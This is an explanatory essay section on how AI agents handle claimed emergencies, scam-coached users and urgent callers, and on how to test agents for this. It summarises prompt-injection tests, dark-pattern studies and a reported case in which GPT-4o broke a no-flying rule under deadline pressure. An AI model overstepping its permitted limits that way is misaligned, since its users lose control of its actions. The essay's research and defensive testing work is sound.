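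## When the user insists, or someone else claims an emergency

After three minutes on the doorstep, the woman may tell the agent to stop checking and just call. Suppose the agent has found a locksmith in the state register but can't confirm that the number on the map is his. It could warn her and then call, or call but limit what whoever answers can learn or charge. It could also decline to use that number and offer her another way to get help.

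### What the user knows

The agent has reason to do as she asks, because she will probably bear the loss and she knows her own situation. She can feel how cold it is and whether the street seems safe, while the agent has only estimated how much the wait harms her. Her impatience is a good reason to raise that estimate.

The earlier threshold formula shows how far this argument goes. Calling an unchecked number is better than dropping it if starting again would cost the user more than

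pL / (1 − p)

With a loss to fraud (L) of $300 and New York's fraud rate (p) of 15.6 percent, this comes to about $55. If she would pay more than that to avoid starting again, she is right to prefer the call to another search. At West Harrison's fraud rate of 83.3 percent, it comes to about $1,500, which few people would pay to shorten a lockout.

The agent can learn from her insistence how harmful a delay would be, but it learns nothing about the locksmith. She may know something about him, such as that he changed her sister's lock last year, so the agent should ask whether she has dealt with the firm before. Asking takes about five seconds.

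The user doesn't always bear the whole loss, because a payment firm may have to refund her, but that is a poor reason to overrule her decision to pay a locksmith $300.

### When the user may be repeating a scammer's instructions

A better reason to overrule a user is that the instruction may really come from a scammer. Someone posing as a member of her bank's fraud team may stay on the phone while the victim moves her savings. He may tell her how to answer the bank's questions, or claim that the bank's staff are involved in the theft. If she then tells her agent "just send it, I know what I'm doing", the agent sees the same words a confident user would type.

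A scammer is unlikely to be coaching the woman in the lockout, because nobody contacted her before she asked for a locksmith. Coaching is much more likely if the phone number or bank account came from a caller, a text or a pop-up, or if someone has told the user to keep the payment secret. The agent can ask, "Did someone contact you about this, and are they on the line now?" A yes is a strong warning, but a no is less informative because a scammer can prepare the user for the question.

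### Whether people read what they approve

A warning helps only if the user takes it in. Some evidence on whether users do comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For a long time, it asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files, and they approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

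Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Fatigue matters less for a locked-out user, who may see only one or two warnings. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

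Human approval would also have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so 110 would still have got through if each command had needed approval from both. An agent that asks the user to confirm after finishing its own checks shouldn't count a "yes" as much extra protection.

A user in an emergency may do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and so had little to lose from a mistake. The permission request also contained no explanation of why the command was dangerous. A user with $5,000 at stake might read the request more carefully, especially if the agent explains the problem. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. In its article, Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands. One customer,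 the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Users were far more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole task, and rejected 39 percent of plans. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted. Still, people seem to think harder about a whole decision than about one step in it. An agent arranging a locksmith should therefore ask for approval once, when it can give the firm's name, the price and whatever it couldn't confirm, rather than before each search and call.

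When an agent asks too many questions, people may turn the questions off. In Claude Code, 62 percent of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests. Similarly, users might start ignoring an agent that warned them about every unfamiliar plumber, and then miss its warning about a fake fraud line.

The wording of a warning matters for a similar reason. "Scams are common. Do you want to continue?" applies to every call, so it gives the user no reason to treat this one differently. "Three locksmiths with different names list this same number" gives her a specific fact to weigh against staying out in the cold. Unlike "this is probably a scam," it also leaves room for an innocent explanation, such as one owner with several trading names.

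### When the user still says yes

If the user has heard a specific warning and still wants the agent to call the locksmith, the agent should call without repeating the warning. Refusing would protect her very little, because she can easily call him herself. She would then probably give him her full address at once, whereas the agent can and should withhold it until he has given his legal name and a total price.

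However, the agent should decline to send $5,000 to an account that a caller supplied, because the money may be impossible to recover and the user may be acting on the caller's instructions. It should explain this in a sentence and offer to call the bank on the number printed on her card. She can still make the transfer herself in the banking app. That takes her longer and gives her bank a chance to question the payment, although a determined scammer will try to talk her through that too.

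Anthropic has a comparable rule for Claude Code. In automatic mode, the check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave that mode or run the command themselves. This rule suits a short list of severe harms. If a designer put every unverified business on the list, users would learn to leave the mode, as many already did with permission requests.

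### When someone else says there is no time

A locksmith may tell the agent that he has another job and needs a deposit now, or the agent may read on a web page that an account will close within the hour. Such a claim would be good evidence of an emergency only if people with real emergencies made it much more often than scammers do, but scammers can make it easily and have every reason to.

An invented example shows what the agent can learn from a caller's demand for immediate action. Of 1,000 callers who say they are from the user's bank, 50 are scammers. Forty-five of the scammers make this demand, and so do 190 of the 950 genuine callers.

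| | Demands immediate action | Doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scammers (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Genuine callers (950) | 190 | 760 |

The demand raises the probability of fraud from 5 percent to 19 percent (45 of 235 urgent calls). It is a warning sign, but four in five of the urgent calls still come from the bank. Genuine emergencies sound like this too, which is the best argument against distrusting everyone who claims one. An agent that hung up on all 235 callers and did nothing more would leave 190 customers without a warning they needed.

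The agent can avoid this choice by ending the call and phoning the bank on the number printed on the card. In the earlier example of a stolen card, a scammer could take $5,000 and each minute of delay cost $20. Obeying an urgent caller would cost the user about $960 on average, while a one-minute call back would cost her $20. A genuine bank employee has no reason to object to the call back, and a caller's insistence on staying on the line is better evidence of fraud than the deadline was.

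Technology companies face a harder version of this problem when police ask for a customer's private data in an emergency. They normally require a court order or other legal demand, but US law lets them disclose the data without one when someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Criminals have posed as police and sent fake emergency requests, sometimes from hacked police email accounts, and some companies have handed over data. A stalker could get his victim's address this way, but a kidnapped child could die if a company refuses a genuine request.

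A genuine police email address shows which account sent the request, but not who was using it. The company can check by phoning the police force on a number it found independently and asking for the officer. The call delays a genuine request by a few minutes, and a company that expects such requests can shorten the delay by collecting the numbers in advance.

Scammers also use AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money at once, perhaps claiming an arrest or a car crash. The victim is frightened and recognizes the voice, so the request may seem already verified. A familiar voice was once fairly good evidence of who was calling, but it is much weaker evidence now that software can copy voices.

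An agent can help by phoning the relative's usual number while the user stays on the line. If he answers and is safe, the emergency is false. If he doesn't answer, the agent has learned little, because someone who has just crashed his car may not pick up either. It should then try another family member, or look up the number of the hospital or police station the caller named and call it. Asking a question that only the relative could answer also helps, provided the answer isn't on social media.

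### What developers' rules require

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, assigns each source of instructions a level of authority. Content at a lower level, including an emotional appeal, can't change how a model interprets rules at a higher one. OpenAI's examples of arguments that should fail include the plea that "1000s of people will die". The model doesn't have to decide whether the plea is true, because the rule stays the same either way.

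Web pages and the output of other software tools have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. The same presumably applies to what a stranger says on the phone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki that an attacker has altered, including one to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should point out that instruction and ask the user to confirm before it changes anything.

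The Model Spec also requires an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must pause. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope. A locksmith who claims an emergency therefore can't raise the agent's spending limit. The agent can't raise it either, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If a driver sets a limit of $200, his phone dies and the last tow truck costs $250, the agent would have to let the truck go. Users could avoid this by agreeing to a higher limit for emergencies in advance.

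OpenAI says a model should ask before "potentially costly actions" if the user may have made a mistake or if it is unclear where an instruction came from. The model should also consider whether the other party is trustworthy and prefer easily reversible steps. But OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", which is consistent with Anthropic's figures. OpenAI also says a model may push back against a bad idea while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions", which supports making the locksmith call after one warning.

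These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on confirmations, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't list. The August update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user repeats a scammer's deadline as fact.

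Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft isn't yet training models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Human control doesn't by itself settle how an agent should respond to an urgent caller, since the caller is human too. The agent also needs to know whose instructions count, and the draft includes a chain of command and guardrails for agents (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command*).

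Rules about whose instructions count should help a model resist a page that tells it to skip its checks, though they don't stop it from calling a false number. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check switched on, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode. Neither result shows how an agent would respond to a frightened caller.

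### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Hospitals have a way to handle emergencies that they can't verify in time. Many restrict which patients' records a doctor can open, but let the doctor override the restriction in an emergency, usually after giving a reason. Hospital staff call this "breaking the glass", after the pane on a fire alarm. It lets a doctor check an unconscious patient's allergies without waiting for an administrator's approval. The software logs who opened the record and when, and someone can review the log later.

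The review can't undo the breach of privacy once a doctor has read a neighbour's record. The system works because the hospital knows who the doctor is and can discipline or dismiss anyone who abuses the override. A scammer on the phone has given a false name and will be gone before anyone reads the log. An agent dealing with a stranger therefore can't rely on the threat of review. It should act before verifying the emergency only if the step is reversible or would do little harm if the claim were false.

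| Step | Act before checking? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze the user's card | Yes, if she has another way to pay | She can usually unfreeze it |
| Hold a seat without paying | Yes | The hold expires |
| Tell a caller who says he is a paramedic about her allergies | Yes | A false caller gains little, and a real one may need it at once |
| Pay a deposit by credit card | Only after a quick check | She may be able to dispute the charge, but a refund isn't certain |
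| Send a bank transfer or cryptocurrency | No | The money may be impossible to recall |
| Read out a one-time code | Never | The code may give a scammer control of the account |

The paramedic example shows that the agent should judge each piece of information separately. If the same caller asks for the user's card number to pay for the ambulance, the agent should refuse, even though it has just told him about her allergies.

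When the agent acts first, it should immediately tell the user what it did and how to reverse it. OpenAI similarly suggests that, for irreversible steps, models record what they have done and outline how to undo or limit the damage. The company that runs the agent should also review a sample of these cases, since users who approve nearly every request probably won't read a log. The company could then learn how often claimed emergencies were real and move steps up or down the table.

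If a payment can't be reversed, reviewing it afterward won't recover the money, so the agent should finish its check before it pays, no matter who says there is no time. This will hurt some people whose emergencies are real. A man who really has been arrested abroad may spend another ten minutes in a cell while the agent finds the police station's number and confirms that he is there.

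## How to test an agent on urgent requests

A designer can write these rules into an agent's instructions and still not know whether the agent will follow them when a user is in trouble. Researchers have tested agents with fake shops, countdown timers on web pages, and deadlines in the agents' instructions. Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, but the tests show several ways an agent can go wrong under pressure.

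### Deadlines in an agent's instructions

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace where AI agents trade with one another. They ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents controlled by a single model. They then made copies of each market, and in each copy one of five models took over the same 20 agents for another seven days. In some copies these agents kept their ordinary instructions, and in others they also had deadlines to meet. Every copy of a market began with the same stock, reputations and unfinished deals, so the deadlines should explain most of any difference between how a model's agents behaved with and without them.

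Agents with deadlines agreed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 for agents without deadlines. Sellers committed misconduct in 19 percent of the purchases completed with deadlines and 14 percent of those completed without. With deadlines, the share was more than 9 percentage points higher in two of the markets but about 1 point lower in the third. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, the overall increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

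This doesn't show that buyers in a hurry fall for more fraud. Misconduct here meant overstating an item's condition, listing an item the seller didn't own, or promising one item to several buyers. The last kind made up all 72 cases without deadlines and 161 of the 170 with them. The buyers in these cases almost always got the item, and someone else lost out.

The two percentages also leave out purchases in which the buyer inspected an item that was missing or worse than described, because a real buyer would presumably have refused it. When those are included, the item was missing or misdescribed in 17 percent of purchases without deadlines (107 of 636) and 15 percent with them (157 of 1,034). Agents also didn't try to skip checks more often when they had deadlines. The number of deals grew by about a third, but attempts to confirm a deal too early, for example before the buyer had inspected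 the item, rose only from 188 to 202.

Even a clear effect would have been hard to explain, because the extra instructions changed several things at once. Agents had to make three sales in five days and two purchases in three days, pay a $400 debt and keep to a lower price limit. They also had to "request proof only when it would change the decision", so an agent that asked for less proof might have been following that instruction rather than reacting to the deadline.

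*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found a larger effect when agents were given goals that conflicted with their rules. GPT-4o complied with 71 percent of its rules under low pressure and 55 percent under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. In one task, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and decided to book a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, the agent found the same problem but apologized and explained that no permitted route existed.

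The Tokyo example comes close to testing urgency alone, but it concerns breaking a rule to meet a deadline, whereas an agent looking for a locksmith can usually check him and still get help to the user. Jiang and Tang's attempts at a remedy are more directly useful. Asking GPT-4o to criticize its own plan first didn't help. Keeping urgent messages away from the part of the agent that made the plan reduced the drop in compliance from 22 to about 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. A designer could try something similar by telling the part of the agent that checks locksmiths the trade, the place and a time limit, but not passing on the user's pleas.

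The wording of a deadline can matter as much as its length. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiating under a time limit reached more agreements when each turn included a short reminder to act with urgency than when it included the exact time remaining. A tester who tries only one wording could therefore conclude that urgency has no effect on an agent that would behave differently with a more insistent user.

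### Countdown timers and fake shops

Web pages can also put pressure on an agent. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026) tested agents on pages with dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend. Eighty of the pages they generated used countdown timers, claims of limited stock and similar pressure. On these pages, agents made the unwanted choice 50 to 87.5 percent of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 22.7 percent for people.

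The researchers also made a version of each generated page without the dark pattern. On those pages the agents never made the unwanted choice and completed at least 98.7 percent of their tasks, so the dark patterns caused the mistakes. A test of urgent requests needs the same kind of matched comparison. But the urgency in this experiment was imposed, and the user had no emergency.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41 percent of the time, and that some patterns that had no effect alone worked in combination. A fake locksmith's website may well combine a countdown with invented reviews and a very low price, so a test that tries each trick separately could miss their combined effect.

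Models differ widely in how often they accept a fake offer, so an average across models is little help to a designer who has to choose one. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test of nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37 percent of the runs, but Claude Opus never did.

Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits, tested recommendations rather than purchases. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent mentioned it without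 comment and 9 percent warned the shopper.

Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9 percent of answers overall recommended a risky site, compared with 16 percent of answers to questions about a brand's regional websites. Podqi counted abandoned web addresses as risky because a scammer could take them over later, so fewer answers would have led to a working scam that day. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

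None of these tests keeps the contact the same and changes only how badly the user needs help, so there is still no direct evidence on whether an agent checks a locksmith more or less carefully when its user is locked out in the cold.

### The same locksmith for two users

A designer can find out by giving the agent the same contact in a calm and an urgent version of one request. In the calm version, the user has lost the key to an empty flat and needs the door open by the end of next week. In the urgent version, she is standing outside that flat at night and it is freezing. The job, the search results, the register and the person who answers the phone are the same in both. Half of the contacts are genuine and half are false, which gives four cells:

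| | Calm request | Urgent request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine contact | Does the agent book him? | Does it book him, and how soon? |
| False contact | Does it turn him away? | Does it turn him away and find someone else in time? |

The agent should start each run with no memory of the others. If it remembers rejecting a locksmith in the calm version, it may simply repeat that decision in the urgent one.

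The urgent request should state the facts and leave out words such as "hurry". A tester can add versions in which the user pleads with the agent to stop checking, or the locksmith claims he has another job and needs a deposit now. Testing these versions separately shows whether the agent responds to the emergency, the user's tone or pressure from the other party. If the agent skips its checks only when the locksmith demands a deposit, the designer needs to fix how the agent handles such pressure but can leave the time limits unchanged.

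The tester should record four things in each run: whether the agent used a false contact, whether it turned away a genuine one, how many minutes passed before genuine help was on the way, and whether the agent told the user about its doubts. Some runs will end without any help, and leaving them out of the average time would make a very strict agent look fast. It is better to report the share of users who had genuine help on the way within, say, ten minutes.

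Testers should also count warnings about both genuine and fake contacts, since an agent that warns about every locksmith will catch all the fake ones without distinguishing them from the genuine ones.

The results depend heavily on which contacts the tester chooses. The false contacts should copy documented scams, such as a fake map listing, a planted PDF or a photo with the wrong number on a real firm's listing. The genuine contacts should include firms that are hard to verify, such as a locksmith with no website and an internet phone number. If all the genuine firms had polished websites, a policy that rejects small businesses would appear to do no harm.

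Some test cases should have no correct contact for the agent to find. TechSpot's *PSA* describes how ChatGPT recommended clones of the Russell & Bromley website. The retailer Next had absorbed the British shoe and handbag brand after it went into administration in January 2026, and the official website no longer existed. A good agent would explain this and stop looking.

The tester should put the false pages in a closed copy of the web. In an experiment described in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools were citing it within a week, although the researchers had little success with most of the other topics they tried. A false locksmith number on the open web could likewise reach someone who is really locked out. The tester should also simulate phone calls,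 so that honest locksmiths don't have to answer hundreds of test calls at midnight.

### Why one score misleads

Suppose the test gives these invented results, with 100 contacts in each cell:

| | Calm request | Urgent request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False contacts stopped | 90 | 97 |
| Genuine contacts turned away | 30 | 53 |

A company that published only the first row could claim that its agent is safer in an emergency. But d', the measure of how well someone tells false from genuine, is about 1.8 in both columns:

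Calm: z(0.90) − z(0.30) = 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.80

Urgent: z(0.97) − z(0.53) = 1.88 − 0.08 = 1.80

The agent has become stricter but no better at recognizing false locksmiths, and it now rejects more than half of the genuine ones. To stop 97 percent of false locksmiths while rejecting only 30 percent of genuine ones, it would need a d' of about 2.4. That would require better evidence, such as a register it hadn't consulted before.

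The value of the extra strictness depends on how common false contacts are. Suppose 1,000 users each ask about one locksmith in New York, at the fraud rate of 15.6 percent used earlier. The stricter agent stops about 11 more of the 156 false locksmiths and turns away about 194 more of the 844 genuine ones. At the earlier illustrative costs for a freezing night, it prevents about $3,300 in fraud but adds about $19,400 in losses for users who have to start again. In West Harrison, where five in six listings were false, the stricter agent would prevent more losses than it added.

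Overall accuracy is also a poor single score, because it depends on the share of contacts in the test that are false. When half are false, the agent is right about 80 percent of calm requests and 72 percent of urgent ones. If nine in ten were false, the same agent would be right about 88 percent of calm requests and 92 percent of urgent ones.

In Schlichtkrull's experiment on planted documents, Llama 3.1 8B relayed none of the false documents when given a source warning, while GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, still relayed a quarter. The published rates cover only false documents, so readers can't tell whether Llama judged the documents well or rejected anything that came with a warning.

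A well-designed agent may score differently in the calm and urgent columns. On a freezing night, it has reason to accept a somewhat higher chance of fraud, so it might stop fewer false contacts and turn away fewer genuine ones. A fall in d' is more worrying, because it means the agent gathered less evidence or used it badly. Even that can be worthwhile if the user got help much sooner, so the table should show the minutes alongside the error rates.

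### How many trials a claim needs

If an agent uses none of 100 false contacts, its true failure rate could still be close to 3 percent. An agent that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the same standard, a company needs about 300 trials without a failure before it can claim a failure rate below 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After n trials without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 3/n. If the agent fails once, the company needs about 475 trials to make the same claim. For a claim about emergencies, the trials must all be false contacts in the urgent version, because success with calm users doesn't count towards it.

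Comparing the calm and urgent versions can take even more trials. Suppose an agent uses 10 percent of false contacts when the user is calm and 20 percent when the request is urgent. A tester needs about 200 false contacts in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the urgent rate is 15 percent, the tester needs nearly 700. Using the same contacts in both versions usually reduces the number needed, because a convincing fake then affects both rates.

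The tester needs many different contacts. If all 300 runs use one fake listing, the results may only show that the agent has learned to recognize that kind of listing. The ChatGPT Health test had a similar weakness, because the clear emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed came from only two illnesses. The tester should also run some of the contacts several times, because a single run in each version could show a difference that has nothing to do with urgency. When Wang and colleagues repeated agents' decisions with exactly the same inputs, 4 to 8 percent of the actions changed.

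Hundreds of runs produce more text than most teams can read, so another language model will probably have to judge whether the agent expressed its doubts clearly. In *BazaarBench*, a GPT-5 judge agreed with human reviewers on 188 of 200 sampled cases, but it could see labels naming each run's model and instructions, which might have influenced it. A model judging an agent's warnings should see only the agent's message to the user and the facts about the contact, and should not be told whether the request was urgent. People should then check a sample from each combination of test conditions.

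### Signs of a bad policy in use

Once an agent is in use, the company doesn't know which contacts are false, and complaints will reveal only some of them. The company can also ask a random sample of users the next day whether help arrived, how long it took and whether the final price matched the quote. It should also watch for signs that the checks themselves are causing harm.

One sign that an agent verifies too much is that users bypass it. The woman locked out of her house may give up after four minutes and call the first locksmith in the search results without checking him. If he defrauds her, the loss won't appear in the agent's records, so the agent's fraud rate could improve while its users become worse off. The company can compare how often people abandon urgent and calm requests before the agent finishes. Some will have found a spare key, so the company should follow up to ask what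 they did instead.

Small genuine firms that never get recommended are harder to notice, because customers don't know which locksmiths the agent rejected. The company could draw 50 active locksmiths at random from a licensing register and see how many the agent would book. If it accepts only firms with a large website and hundreds of reviews, the policy is probably selecting for size. The agent does have some reason to be more careful with lesser-known names, since in Podqi's test, according to Antipov, risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands. But a small firm that passes the checks should get the job. The company should also give rejected firms a way to correct an old address or phone number.

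The agent may also check one planted page against another. Its records might then show that it confirmed every contact number with a second source, even if the same scammer created both sources. Reviewers can look for this in a sample of the contacts the agent accepted. They can also test for it in the closed copy of the web by putting a false number on one page, then on three, then on ten. If the agent accepts the number more readily as the copies increase, it is relying on how many pages list the number instead of checking those pages.

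A pass rate close to 100 percent is suspicious in a trade where false listings are common. The agent's source may have already removed the fakes, or the check may not detect them. Running the check on a few known fakes will usually show which explanation is right.

The company should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model or the search system, and every few months even if it changes nothing. The share of risky answers in Podqi's test fell from 12 to 7 percent between two rounds in the same month, so a result can be out of date within weeks. Each round should include some types of scam that are new to the agent. Otherwise, the designers may improve its score on old scams while scammers switch to other types.
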